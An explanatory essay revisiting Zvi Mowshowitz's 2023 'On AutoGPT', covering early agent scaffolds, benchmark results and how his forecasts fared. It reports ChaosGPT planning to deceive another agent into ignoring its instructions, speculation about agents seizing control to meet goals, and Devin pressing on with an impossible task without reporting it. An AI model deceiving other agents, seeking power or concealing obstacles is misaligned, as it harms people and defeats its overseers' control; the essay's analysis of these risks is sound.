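# Zvi Mowshowitz's "On AutoGPT" (2023) and how AI agents developed afterwards

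## AutoGPT and what Mowshowitz argued about it in April 2023

AutoGPT is an open-source program that runs a language model in a loop so the model can work towards a goal with little help from its user. The game developer Toran Bruce Richards released it on March 30, 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. By mid-April it topped the trending list on GitHub, the site where programmers share code.

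That month, in *On AutoGPT*, Zvi Mowshowitz tried to work out how useful such programs were and whether people should fear them. He published the post in his Substack newsletter about AI, and readers also discussed it on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long been interested in the dangers of AI.

A language model such as GPT-4 predicts text. It responds to a prompt, then does nothing until someone enters another. It can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent is a language model in a loop with tools, such as web search or the ability to run code, and it chooses its next action in pursuit of a goal. This usage has lasted, and the programmer Simon Willison now thinks of agents as language models that call tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model that supplies the prompts, tools, memory and loop. AutoGPT's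 novelty was entirely in its scaffold. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* pointed out in April 2023 that nobody had trained a new model to build AutoGPT.

### One goal through the loop

For *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, Chen read the code of several agents and gave AutoGPT the job of planning a birthday party for a daughter who likes unicorns. The scaffold first assembles a prompt containing the goal, a list of commands the program can run (search Google, read a file, write a file, execute code) and as much of the history as fits in the context window. It sends this to OpenAI's model with instructions to reply in a fixed format that ordinary code can read, giving the reasoning first and then one command.

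In Chen's example, the model produced an ordered list of subtasks. It proposed to start with any notes on the daughter's tastes, which would help with the theme and decorations, then move on to the venue, guest list, catering and budget, and finally consider what might go wrong. For its first action, it chose to open a file named "daughter_preferences.txt".

AutoGPT could then call the model a second time to ask whether the proposed action was good and why. After the command ran, AutoGPT stored the outcome and started another round with that outcome in the prompt, and the model could add, drop or reorder tasks. A web search would have added some facts about party venues to the history, but this command could only produce an error because the model had made up the file it named.

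The history soon outgrows the context window, so the scaffold stores it in external memory. Many users attached a vector database, which retrieves passages by similarity of meaning. Chen thought a plain data file worked just as well.

By default, a person had to approve each step before AutoGPT took it. Users could switch to a "continuous mode", which removed the need for approval for a set number of steps or without limit. Latent Space warned that this mode was very likely to go wrong and needed close watching. It could also be expensive, since OpenAI charged for every call. In *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, Kahn (2023) quoted the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who considered an accidental bill from OpenAI the most immediate risk.

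BabyAGI, the other program in Kahn's story, came out on April 2. Its maker, Yohei Nakajima, a partner at the venture capital firm Untapped Capital, had noticed people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder" for their start-ups and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. Nakajima realized that the prototype would do better as a general task agent only after a friend came up with the name. BabyAGI has four parts. One gathers relevant context from memory, another carries out the task at the top of the list, a third writes new tasks based on the result, and the last reorders the list. The first version took fewer than 150 lines of code, compared with roughly 7,300 for AutoGPT. It did not act on its own answers, while AutoGPT could send tweets, generate images and start further agents.

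Mowshowitz had at first confused the two programs. He had believed that a venture capitalist who could not code made AutoGPT in a few days, and he corrected this in the post. The investor had in fact made the simpler program, which Mowshowitz mistakenly called "BabyGPT", and had used GPT-4 to write both the code and the paper describing it. The claim that a non-programmer could build an agent in days was true only of the simpler program.

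### What the first agents could do

Mowshowitz wrote that AutoGPT had so far accomplished "absolutely nothing", then admitted that this was not quite fair. Some users found it good at market research, and faster than GPT-4 or Bing's chatbot. But the favourable reports covered tasks that those tools could already do, and the gain was mostly that users had to prompt the program less often. AutoGPT also lost focus, got stuck in loops and left work half finished. Mowshowitz found it striking how few people were boasting of results, even though he knew that most would rather use a new tool than write about it.

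Others who tried the programs had much the same impression. A reporter for Tom's Hardware tried both AutoGPT and BabyAGI and could not find one practical use that either handled well. Kahn had collected more positive accounts of people using agents to find sales prospects, prepare for podcasts, or write and debug software. But many of these were videos on Twitter, and Chen found some of the demonstrations astounding but also called them cherry-picked.

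Chen compared the agents to a new business-school graduate, very good at describing a plausible solution and very poor at carrying it out. An agent might get an error when opening a tweet because it had not logged in, then be stuck because it did not recognize that logging in might help. One user who had spent several days with both programs found that they went off track even when writing a series of blog posts from a ready-made list, although GPT-4 seemed coherent enough in conversation. The user concluded that a person in a chat supplies steady hints and small corrections without noticing how much they help, and that the agent's loop removes them. Researchers soon measured this weakness with benchmarks.

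### Why he expected large jumps

Mowshowitz took the idea seriously despite these problems. The program was two weeks old, its interface was terrible, and nobody had yet tried the obvious fixes for looping and distraction. He expected memory, plug-ins and ways for a person to steer the program to improve even if the underlying models did not. Tinkering would also show which weaknesses came from the model and which a better scaffold could fix.

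He expected sudden improvement mainly because tasks an agent can do reliably become steps in larger tasks. In programming, a recursive function solves a problem by calling itself on smaller and smaller pieces, until a piece is small enough to solve directly. AutoGPT treats its goals similarly. It breaks "plan a party" into "find a venue" and other tasks, and breaks "find a venue" into a web search, which it can simply run. If an agent can find a venue reliably, that whole job becomes a single step in a larger job. Once the agent can do the larger job reliably, that job can become a step in a still larger one.

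Mowshowitz put no numbers on this, but a little arithmetic shows why the progress might come in jumps. Say an agent gets each step right 90 percent of the time and a single mistake ruins the job. Ten steps in a row then succeed about 35 percent of the time, which is useless. At 99 percent per step, the same ten-step job succeeds about 90 percent of the time, and people can start to build on it. A hundred-step job would still fail more often than not, and would have to wait until the figure for each step reached something like 99.9 percent. (Real agents can sometimes notice a mistake and repair it, so the true relation is looser than this.)

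Mowshowitz's argument depends on the subtasks becoming reliable, but he did not show that better scaffolds could make them so. Chen thought that agents able to do whatever people do online would need much more capable models. Mowshowitz said he was highly uncertain about how far or how fast the approach could go, and he spent part of the post answering Sarah Constantin, who thought truly dangerous agents were unlikely before the 2040s.

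### The agent overhang

Mowshowitz thought people should build agents soon, to avoid what he called an agent overhang. The danger was that models would become very capable before anyone turned them into agents, so that strong agents would appear suddenly.

Mowshowitz began by observing that GPT-4 by itself has no goals, which limits its usefulness but also has advantages. He imagined a distant successor, far better than people at a wide range of tasks, that would answer a question about how to build safe fusion plants and then stop, without trying to get them built. People could use such answers to become wiser before they built anything with goals of its own. Keeping AI free of goals was his Plan A. He doubted that this was technically possible, because a model that predicts human writing extremely well must in some sense have learned how people pursue goals, and he could not rule out that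 training would also produce goals in the model.

The larger obstacle, in Mowshowitz's view, was that people would turn models into agents as quickly as they could, whatever anyone advised. The only open question was how capable the models would be when that happened. If people built the first agents from very strong models, everyone else would have no experience with agents and no time to correct errors. If they started with weak models, the early agents would fail while failures did little harm, and each generation would be only somewhat stronger than the last. Some of those failures might serve as fire alarms, alerting people to a danger in time for them to act before it became severe. Mowshowitz therefore thought it safer for people to build weak agents early than to build strong ones later, with respect to both lesser risks such as malware and threats to human survival.

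Mowshowitz seems to have seen that a warning is useless if everyone explains it away. The programmer Amjad Masad had suggested that the ultimate test for an agent was to make money. Mowshowitz asked whether anyone would commit in advance to being worried if an agent made money by itself, after costs and without a tight cap on the amount. He asked what the right trigger would be if that was the wrong one. He also proposed giving an agent a goal in an online game, such as gathering as much gold as possible, to see whether it would take over the game world.

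Mowshowitz pointed to ChaosGPT as evidence of what people would do with agents. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* described it as a modified AutoGPT running on GPT-3.5, an older model than GPT-4. According to The Quint, an April 5 video showed that its five goals were to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation and attain immortality. The user turned on continuous mode despite a warning that the program might run forever or do things the user would not normally authorise.

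Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) described what ChaosGPT did next. It searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found an article on the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It decided to tweet about the bomb to attract like-minded followers. It also started a second agent to help with the research. When the second agent replied that it was interested only in peace, ChaosGPT planned to deceive it into ignoring its instructions. The plan failed, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google. At that point, its only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

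Mowshowitz thought this partly answered people who ask why an AI would ever want to destroy humanity, since somebody will tell it to. One reader reported that the most common trial task on AutoGPT's chat server was "make paperclips", a joke about the thought experiment in which an AI with that single goal uses up the Earth to achieve it. Mowshowitz also worried about well-meaning users. A powerful enough agent told to end world hunger, or just to deliver coffee at eight every morning as reliably as possible, might take control because that would be the surest way to succeed.

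ChaosGPT is good evidence of what people will try to do with agents, but very weak evidence about how dangerous agents are, because it failed through lack of ability. OpenAI can also stop an AutoGPT built on its models by cutting off access, since the agent has to call those models over the internet at every step. The investor Nathan Benaich told Kahn that free, open models might one day match GPT-4. OpenAI could not stop agents that run on those models this way, which is some reason to prefer finding out what agents do while access can still be cut off.

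### Two objections from readers

Mowshowitz wrote, with some sarcasm, that "we've checked with actual humans" about not turning models into agents, and that it hadn't gone well. A LessWrong commenter called this really bad reasoning, because the only evidence that restraint had failed was AutoGPT itself, and hardly anyone had asked for restraint. According to the commenter, people in AI safety had long been suspicious of such agents, but their resistance had been weak, and those who worked on policy were not calling for bans or even for withdrawing ChatGPT's new plug-ins.

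The commenter was right about the checking, since people cannot refuse a request that nobody has made. A weaker version of the premise still holds. BabyAGI was a tiny program made by an investor new to GitHub, so a polite request would have had to persuade everyone in the world with that much skill and access to a good model. Rules for the few companies that sold such access might have achieved more, but Mowshowitz did not discuss them. He took it as clear that nobody could stop people from building agents, and his whole argument depends on that political judgement.

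A related complaint was that agents had arrived too early. In the discussion of *Auto GPT open sourced disaster*, an alarmed post from around the same time, one participant saw nothing wrong with such agents if there was enough research on alignment, the study of how to give AI systems goals that match ours. Another replied that the agents were clearly coming before the research, but still found Mowshowitz's case for early agents, made in an earlier news round-up, compelling. The two views can be reconciled, since researchers need agents to exist in order to study them.

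Seth Herd, who worked in cognitive psychology and neuroscience for about two decades before moving to AI alignment, raised the other objection. Herd agreed with most of the post but thought that such agents were easy to align, at least on the surface, because their goals are written in a prompt. A user can tell one to make a lot of money selling shoes and also to make the world a better place, and it will try to do both. Herd expected users who left out simple safeguards, such as a spending limit, to suffer disasters, and expected the publicity to pressure everyone else to run safer agents. Herd's follow-up, *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, treated AutoGPT as an early case of a larger design modelled on human thought, with a language model as its central component.

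Someone replied to Herd's comment that GPT-4 behaved well because OpenAI had trained it aggressively to do so. They argued that anyone with a copy of a model could train the good behaviour out again, and that copies had begun to leak, as Meta's Llama had. They added that the money and effort companies had put into alignment showed, if anything, that it was hard. Herd granted that agents benefited from this training and made a narrower claim, that users can and should include in an agent's top-level goals an instruction to check with them before doing anything that might hurt people. Herd had conceded from the start that this leaves deeper problems unsolved, including whether an agent's alignment stays stable over time.

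In a separate exchange under the post, two commenters tested a small part of the question. They described an AI assistant that is asked by a man named Tom to end cancer and kills all life on Earth so that no cancer can occur, then asked language models whether it had satisfied his request. One commenter asked GPT-3 four times and counted two of the answers as technically yes. The other got four hedged answers from ChatGPT with GPT-4 and had the model reduce each to one word, which was no every time. Eight answers to one question are weak evidence, but the first commenter took this as tentative good news, while noting that the fault might lie in the scaffold instead. A badly designed agent could fill its log with warnings and still carry on, because the one step that checks progress looks only at the goal.

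ChaosGPT complicates Herd's point. In April 2023, its user filled the part of the prompt that can hold an ethical goal with five catastrophic ones, so this kind of alignment protects the public only when users mean well and think ahead. That is not a reason to delay weak agents, however. If safeguards are easy to write, people may as well learn to write them now, though Herd did not promise that the same instructions would constrain a much stronger model.

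### The 24 forecasts

Mowshowitz ended with 24 numbered forecasts, on subjects ranging from AutoGPT's near-term limits to office software, the ways agents would go wrong, and virtual worlds full of artificial characters. He described them as thinking out loud. Only three include dates, and he apologised for omitting the rest because he could not tell whether to think in weeks, months or years. His one general guess about timing was that agents would begin to matter economically once they could use something like GPT-4.5, or in about a year if that took a long time.

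An undated forecast is hard to prove wrong because its defenders can always ask for more time. The four grades used here partly account for this. A forecast is **right** if the events happened roughly when its wording led readers to expect them, and **right but late** if they happened well after that. It is **wrong** if the opposite happened, or if a stated date passed and nothing similar followed. It is graded **cannot be told** if it is too vague to check or there isn't good evidence either way.

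In forecast 24, Mowshowitz predicted that the whole list would look silly and wrong and that he would change his mind on a lot of it, likely by the end of May, assuming nothing crazier happened first. He can't have meant this literally, because if everything on the list were wrong, forecast 24 would be wrong too. There is no way to tell whether the forecast came true, since "silly" is a matter of taste and outsiders can hardly check how many of his opinions a writer revised in six or seven weeks.

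## 2023 and 2024: the first agents disappoint

In forecast 1, Mowshowitz predicted that AutoGPT and similar programs would remain severely limited in the short term and could fairly be called "overhyped". He expected improvements to bring neither a string of major incidents nor major accomplishments.

The first agents attracted plenty of hype. According to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*, AutoGPT passed 100,000 stars on April 21, 2023 on GitHub, where users star projects they like. That put it ahead of established software such as Node.js. The venture capital firm called the traction of agents undeniable, but even it thought it was unclear how useful they were for real tasks.

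### The GAIA benchmark

The main test, *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), came out in November 2023. It has 466 questions that are simple for people but usually take several steps to answer. One of its six authors worked at AutoGPT. One question asks how many patients enrolled in a 2018 clinical trial on acne and a stomach bacterium, according to a US government website. The person who wrote it needed eight minutes of searching and clicking to find the answer, 90. Every question has one short correct answer, so a program can mark the responses.

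The questions come in three levels. Level 1 questions generally require no more than five steps and at most one tool, and Level 2 questions require roughly five to ten steps and several tools. Level 3 questions can require any number of steps and tools.

The researchers tried GPT-4 alone, inside AutoGPT, and with ChatGPT plug-ins, which let it browse the web or run code. AutoGPT chose its own tools, but a person had to pick the plug-ins for each question. The appendix of the paper gives these percentages of correct answers:

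| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4 inside AutoGPT | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plug-ins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 |
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 |

Across all the questions, people scored about 92 percent and GPT-4 with plug-ins about 15 percent. Weighting each level by its number of questions gives AutoGPT just under 5 percent and GPT-4 alone just over 4 percent, so AutoGPT's loop added almost nothing to GPT-4's score. At Level 2, AutoGPT answered about one question in 245 correctly. It was also slow, averaging 7.6 minutes per Level 1 question, compared with 6.8 minutes for people and about 11 seconds for GPT-4 alone.

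In the main text of the paper, Mialon and colleagues described AutoGPT's results as disappointing compared with GPT-4 alone, even at Level 1, though the appendix put AutoGPT ahead. They suspected that the way AutoGPT called GPT-4 might be at fault and wanted a new evaluation.

The plug-in scores should also be read with caution, because the researchers chose whichever plug-ins they guessed would help most. They describe the result as an estimate of GPT-4's potential that would be hard to reproduce. Part of the gap between AutoGPT and GPT-4 with plug-ins therefore comes from having a person choose the tools. This fits the early user's complaint that agents went astray without the small corrections people make in a chat.

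### Better results on narrow tasks

AutoGPT had looked better five months earlier. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, June 2023) tested it in two simulated environments. WebShop is a copy of an online store with about 1.2 million products from Amazon. The agent receives a description, such as a folding storage box in faux leather with certain dimensions, and has to buy a matching item. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop.

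AutoGPT running on GPT-4 succeeded at 24 percent of 50 shopping tasks and 48.5 percent of 134 household tasks. Programs that researchers had trained on demonstrations of these tasks succeeded at 22.7 and 30.6 percent, while GPT-4 had no special training for either. AutoGPT's lead on shopping amounts to less than one task out of 50, but its lead on household tasks is substantial. When it ran on GPT-3.5 instead, its scores fell to 12 and 7.5 percent.

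Yang and colleagues also put the trained programs' suggestions into GPT-4's prompt and told it to use its own judgement. That raised its best scores to 32 percent on shopping and 51.5 percent on household tasks.

These results are compatible with GAIA's. AutoGPT did well only compared with other programs, and it still failed most of the tasks. The tasks were also much narrower than GAIA's. In the simulated store, an agent can do little besides search, click on an item, go back or buy. The researchers described each action to AutoGPT as a tool and included one to three examples of its use, because AutoGPT performed poorly without them. To answer GAIA's questions, an agent must use the open web with no such guidance, and only an exact answer counts as correct.

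### How errors compound

The arithmetic that suggested progress would come in jumps also helps explain these failures. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, *n* steps in a row succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent with a 95 percent chance of success at each step would therefore complete a 20-step task 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it would complete the task 82 percent of the time.

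The odds of finishing a task drop to even when *p*ⁿ equals one half, so *n* = ln(0.5)/ln(*p*). That is about 14 steps when *p* is 95 percent and about 69 when it is 99 percent. Cutting the error rate to a fifth therefore makes the feasible task about five times as long, and a model that seems only slightly better in conversation may be far more useful in a loop.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. GAIA allows a crude check of both assumptions. If Level 2 questions are about twice as long as Level 1 questions, then the score at Level 2 should be roughly the square of the score at Level 1:

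- GPT-4 with plug-ins should have scored 9.2 percent, and it scored 9.7.
- People should have dropped to 88.2 percent, but they scored 91.8.
- AutoGPT should have scored 2.1 percent, but it scored 0.4.
- GPT-4 alone should have scored 0.8 percent, but it scored 2.6.

The levels are loosely defined and some of these numbers come from only a handful of questions, so the close match for plug-ins may be luck. Still, the departures from the formula make sense. People notice mistakes and go back to correct them, while AutoGPT puts the result of a bad step into its next prompt, where it can cause another. GPT-4 alone was not really working through a chain of actions, and Mialon and colleagues found that it answered some questions from memorised facts.

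Forecast 1 was **right**. AutoGPT was a sensation in April, and by November it was barely better than the model it ran on.

### AutoGPT becomes a workflow builder

Forecasts 2 and 3 are about the agents that would succeed. In forecast 2, Mowshowitz expected viable uses "even relatively soon", in bounded tasks made up of subtasks that agents could already handle. He expected agents to save people from working through a list by hand, but not to find creative solutions.

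In forecast 3, Mowshowitz expected the best agents to be less universal and less automatic, at least for a while. They would mostly use a known set of tricks, with many restrictions and a lot of manual checking, and many would stop and ask a person for help when needed.

A company formed around AutoGPT in 2023 and hired most of the people who maintained the code, according to AI Engineer, which puts the company's reported funding that year at $12 million. In September 2024, *Introducing the AutoGPT Platform* (Richards, 2024) announced a quite different product. Users build a workflow by connecting blocks, each of which performs one action, such as sending an email, processing data or calling a language model. Richards promised "specific constraints" that would make the results reliable and predictable.

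AutoGPT's documentation now describes an agent as "essentially an automated workflow that you design". The user does the planning, which the language model did in the original program. Richards pointed out that an agent on the platform does not have to use AI.

The original program still exists as AutoGPT Classic. AutoGPT describes it as the "former heart" of the project and warns that nobody will fix its security problems. Its users still have to authorise every action. AutoGPT claims that the program can carry out any task, but adds in a footnote that "it isn't quite there yet". In another notice, AutoGPT calls the program an experiment that has finished its initial research phase, and directs people to the new platform.

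By late 2026, the company had partly returned to its original idea. AutoGPT now sells a "team of AI experts" that draft sales emails, write LinkedIn posts or sort an inbox, coordinated by an agent called Otto. But each expert has a narrow job, customers are supposed to review the work, and those who want precise control can still use the workflow builder.

### Devin

The next agent to cause a comparable stir was Devin, which the start-up Cognition announced on March 12, 2024. Devin was built for a much narrower purpose, writing software. It has its own web browser, code editor and command line, and people give it jobs by chatting with it.

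*Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) reported results on SWE-bench, a test in which a program has to fix real problems that users have reported in open-source software. Cognition, Devin's developer, tested it on a random quarter of the benchmark. Devin fixed 13.86 percent of the problems without help, compared with a previous best of 1.96 percent. The best earlier model had fixed 4.80 percent even when told exactly which files to edit. The earlier models had written their fixes in one attempt, while Devin could run its code, see what went wrong and try again, so some of the improvement probably came from the scaffold.

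Mowshowitz responded within days in *On Devin* (2024), writing that agents were working better with the current generation of models than "we anticipated" and would get much better with GPT-5. He normally assumed that demonstrations were cherry-picked, but made an exception because Patrick Collison, whom he considered credible, said these were not. Collison was not a neutral source, since Wu thanked him as one of Cognition's supporters. Mowshowitz also misread the headline number as the share of paid freelance jobs on the website Upwork that Devin could complete.

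Cognition had released a video of Devin doing a job from Upwork. According to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*, the software developer Carl Brown showed in April 2024 that Devin had not done the job the client advertised and had spent time fixing errors in code it had written. The client later backed Brown's account.

Some readers expected very fast progress. One commenter on *On Devin* had bet a friend, at even odds, that an agent would score at least 80 percent on SWE-bench within six months. The commenter lost and paid, adding that flaws in the benchmark had probably made the bet impossible to win. Another commenter had explained that some of the benchmark's hidden tests require a piece of code to have a particular name, which the task description never mentions.

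Devin went on general sale in December 2024 for $500 a month. Husain, Flath and Whitaker, of the research lab Answer.AI, tried it for a month on tasks from their own work. They reported 14 failures, 3 successes and 3 inconclusive results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Devin copied data from the note-taking service Notion into a Google spreadsheet and built a program for checking claims about past positions of Jupiter and Saturn. But it failed at similar-looking tasks, and the team could find no pattern that predicted which tasks would work. One of them spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature, then gave up and wrote it without Devin in about 90 minutes.

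Mowshowitz had warned that AIs tend not to tell a manager that a project is a bad idea, and that they write code without enough thought for who will maintain it. The Answer.AI team ran into both problems with Devin. They asked it to combine several applications in a single deployment on a hosting service that does not allow this, and it spent more than a day trying, at times relying on features that did not exist. On another task, it produced "spaghetti code", and reading it was more confusing than writing the program from scratch would have been.

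The trial was small, and several of the failures involved nbdev, a programming tool that the lab depends on and that Devin never mastered. But a separate test had a similar result. In *Testing Devin*, tuliren (2024), an engineer at Liquid AI, gave Devin ten tasks at a total cost of $212. Devin fully succeeded at only the simplest task and partly succeeded at another.

Four months later, this engineer was also paying for Devin for personal projects. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months*, tuliren (2025) compared it to giving each engineer three to five interns. The number could not go much higher because the engineer still had to finish the interns' work. Devin still failed when tasks became even slightly more complex, but it was always available, and tuliren considered the subscription a good investment.

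Forecast 2 was **right but late**. Agents became useful for bounded tasks, but the Answer.AI team still could not reliably identify those tasks at the end of 2024, and tuliren's endorsement came two years after the forecast. Forecast 3 was **right**. AutoGPT was no longer meant to be universal, Devin began with a single profession, and the Answer.AI team went back to tools such as the code editor Cursor, in which a person directs each step. The forecast was weakest in predicting that many agents would know when to ask for help. Devin asked for passwords when it needed them, but did not stop and report that a task was impossible.

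### Office assistants

In forecast 4, Mowshowitz expected Microsoft's office assistant, and Google's if it was any good, to have a big impact and overshadow agents for a time. He expected most people to stick with these "known to be safe" tools for a good while.

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook. Microsoft announced it in March 2023 and put it on sale to large companies that November, but took more than two years to disclose how many seats it had sold. In October 2025, Microsoft told investors that its Copilots, including those for coding, security and consumers, had together passed 150 million monthly users. The advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) noted that Microsoft had still not given a sales figure for Microsoft 365 Copilot.

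The figure finally came in January 2026. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*, compared the 15 million seats with Microsoft 365's 450 million commercial subscribers, a share of only about 3 percent. Growth then sped up. At the end of July, Law (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats*, reported that sales had doubled in six months and that customers were also using agents more. In October, Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reported that the number of Copilot customers paying by usage had grown by more than 75 percent in a quarter.

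Forecast 4 was **wrong**, though this is the most debatable of the first four grades. Mowshowitz predicted that tools like Copilot would have a big impact and that most people would choose them. More than two years after Copilot's launch, about one subscriber in thirty had a paid seat, and the sharpest growth came in 2026, alongside the growth of agents. Copilot very likely had more users in 2024 than AutoGPT-style agents, but those agents had few users. The count of paid seats also excludes people who use a more basic chat version.

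### Virtual worlds

The last three forecasts in this group came from an experiment that had gone much better than AutoGPT. In April 2023, researchers at Stanford and Google published *Generative Agents*, in which language models controlled 25 characters in a small virtual town. Each character started with a name, an occupation, some relationships and an idea of how to spend the day. The scaffold recorded what the character saw and did, and retrieved the memories that seemed most relevant to the current situation. It periodically prompted the model to draw broader conclusions from those memories. The model also wrote a daily plan and could change it when something happened.

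The researchers then let the town run. In the best-known episode, they made one character want to hold a Valentine's Day party. The characters invited one another, and some turned up at the right time.

Compounding error matters less in a town like this, because a character who forgets an appointment or changes plans is still believable. On GAIA, one wrong step can ruin an answer. That may be why agents could seem lifelike in the town while they failed at simple research.

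In forecast 21, Mowshowitz predicted that early game systems would appear within a few months and that the first popular and fun one would arrive within the year, even without much better models. He expected "lots of them in 2024", from classrooms to very adult themes.

The early systems came on time, but no popular ones followed. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz released AI Town, a free kit for building such worlds, in August 2023. In late 2024, the start-up Altera put up to 1,000 agents into Minecraft, but this was a research project. The closest to a hit was inZOI, a South Korean rival to *The Sims*, which sold a million copies in the first week after its release in March 2025. A small language model could guide its characters, but only as an optional, experimental feature. Forecast 21 was **wrong**, because its main claim was about popularity and both of its deadlines passed without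 a popular system.

In forecast 22, Mowshowitz predicted that some of these worlds would provide good data on whether agents seek power, and would make it clear that an agent can take over a virtual world if conditions allow. He also predicted that many people would dismiss the result as unfair. For a fair test, he had written, the agent's goal must not mention taking over, the agent must know how to play, and it must have some way to gain power beyond strengthening a single character. He suggested Eve Online, where players can pay for subscriptions with the game's own currency. An agent that made a profit could keep opening new accounts until it had filled the world.

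The 25-character town could not settle the question because, as Mowshowitz observed, it had no economy and nothing that pushed the characters to pursue long-term goals or gather resources. The outcome of forecast 22 **cannot be determined** because there were no popular worlds to supply the data.

In forecast 23, Mowshowitz expected versions of these worlds to become the best-known use of virtual reality and make it much more popular. He also expected big efforts to build a physical version, like the robot theme park in the television series *Westworld*. The forecast was **wrong**. There were no hit worlds to draw people to headsets, and in January 2026 Meta, the largest headset maker, cut roughly a tenth of the staff in its headset division and closed several of its virtual reality game studios.

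## 2025 and 2026: why agents began to work

In forecast 17, Mowshowitz predicted that agents would perform much better with the next generation of language models, and that versions built on GPT-5 would be much more robust and "a lot scarier". He had guessed that agents would have an economic impact with GPT-4.5 or, failing that, after about a year.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 at the end of February 2025, 22 months after the post. In the same week, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, an agent that works in the command line and can edit files, run code and read error messages. Claude Code was among the first coding agents that large numbers of programmers used every day. OpenAI's Codex followed in May.

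The match in dates was a coincidence. GPT-4.5 was a larger model trained in the conventional way, and it got a muted response, according to *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, daily.dev's summary of an article by the researcher Sebastian Raschka. A change in training contributed more to the new agents than model size did. Mowshowitz was right that agents would come to work, but his fallback date, around April 2024, was too early. A month after Devin's announcement, agents still failed at most of the tasks people gave them.

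### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, has the best-known measure of the improvement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It gives agents the same tasks, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success, *p*, from the time *t* that a person needs:

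*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the agent's 50 percent time horizon, the value of *t* at which it has an even chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

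| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The first two rows help explain why agents disappointed people for so long. A year after AutoGPT, a leading new model still could not handle longer tasks than GPT-4 could.

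The estimate in the last row is very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks that long and had only guessed how long many of them would take a human. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March thought this forecast was much too conservative. In May, METR added a warning that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

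The horizons in the table depend on how long the tasks take people, and those times may be wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was therefore easy, but GPT-5's horizon was already well beyond 30 minutes.

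The horizons also do not fit the simple arithmetic of compounding error. If an agent had the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, its 80 percent horizon would be about a third of its 50 percent horizon. METR's first estimates for Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50 percent and just over one hour at 80 percent, or about a fourteenth. Length is evidently only part of what makes a task hard. On tasks of roughly two hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

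Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the job took 11 days. The work suited agents unusually well, because the old program showed exactly what the new one should do. Even so, it was an advance on eighteen months earlier, when Devin had failed at small features.

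Forecast 17 was **right**. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Mowshowitz thought a much later model was no better than a cheaper model from the same family for most purposes, but worth using for the difficult, complex or long tasks that AutoGPT had failed at.

### Learning to recover from mistakes

In Understanding AI's *Nathan Lambert on the rise of thinking*, the researcher Nathan Lambert described language models that have had only their initial training as mostly autocomplete. They learn by imitation, which has a weakness that matters little in a single answer but a lot when a model runs in a loop.

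The journalist Timothy B. Lee explained this in a 2025 article for Understanding AI that begins with AutoGPT and BabyAGI. One of his examples is a program that learns to steer in a racing game by copying a good human driver. It does well until it drifts slightly off the human's line. It then sees a view of the track that was not in its training data, so it steers worse and drifts further. An agent that tries to open a file that does not exist has a similar problem, because few of the documents it learned from show someone making that mistake and correcting it.

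Suppose a program makes an error on 1 percent of steps in familiar situations. In a 100-step task, about 1 step will go wrong if the program recovers from each error at once, but about 37 will if it never recovers, because the first error spoils every step after it. Teaching a program to recover can therefore help far more than making its errors slightly rarer.

Lee also cited a reporter who drew Bing's chatbot into a strange and disturbing conversation, which Lee thought had no precedent in the chatbot's training documents. A reader objected that it surely did, since the internet is full of fiction about chatbots. Another replied that such fiction would be a tiny share of the total. The first reader's objection is somewhat persuasive for conversations but much less so for agents, because people rarely write down the dead ends in their work.

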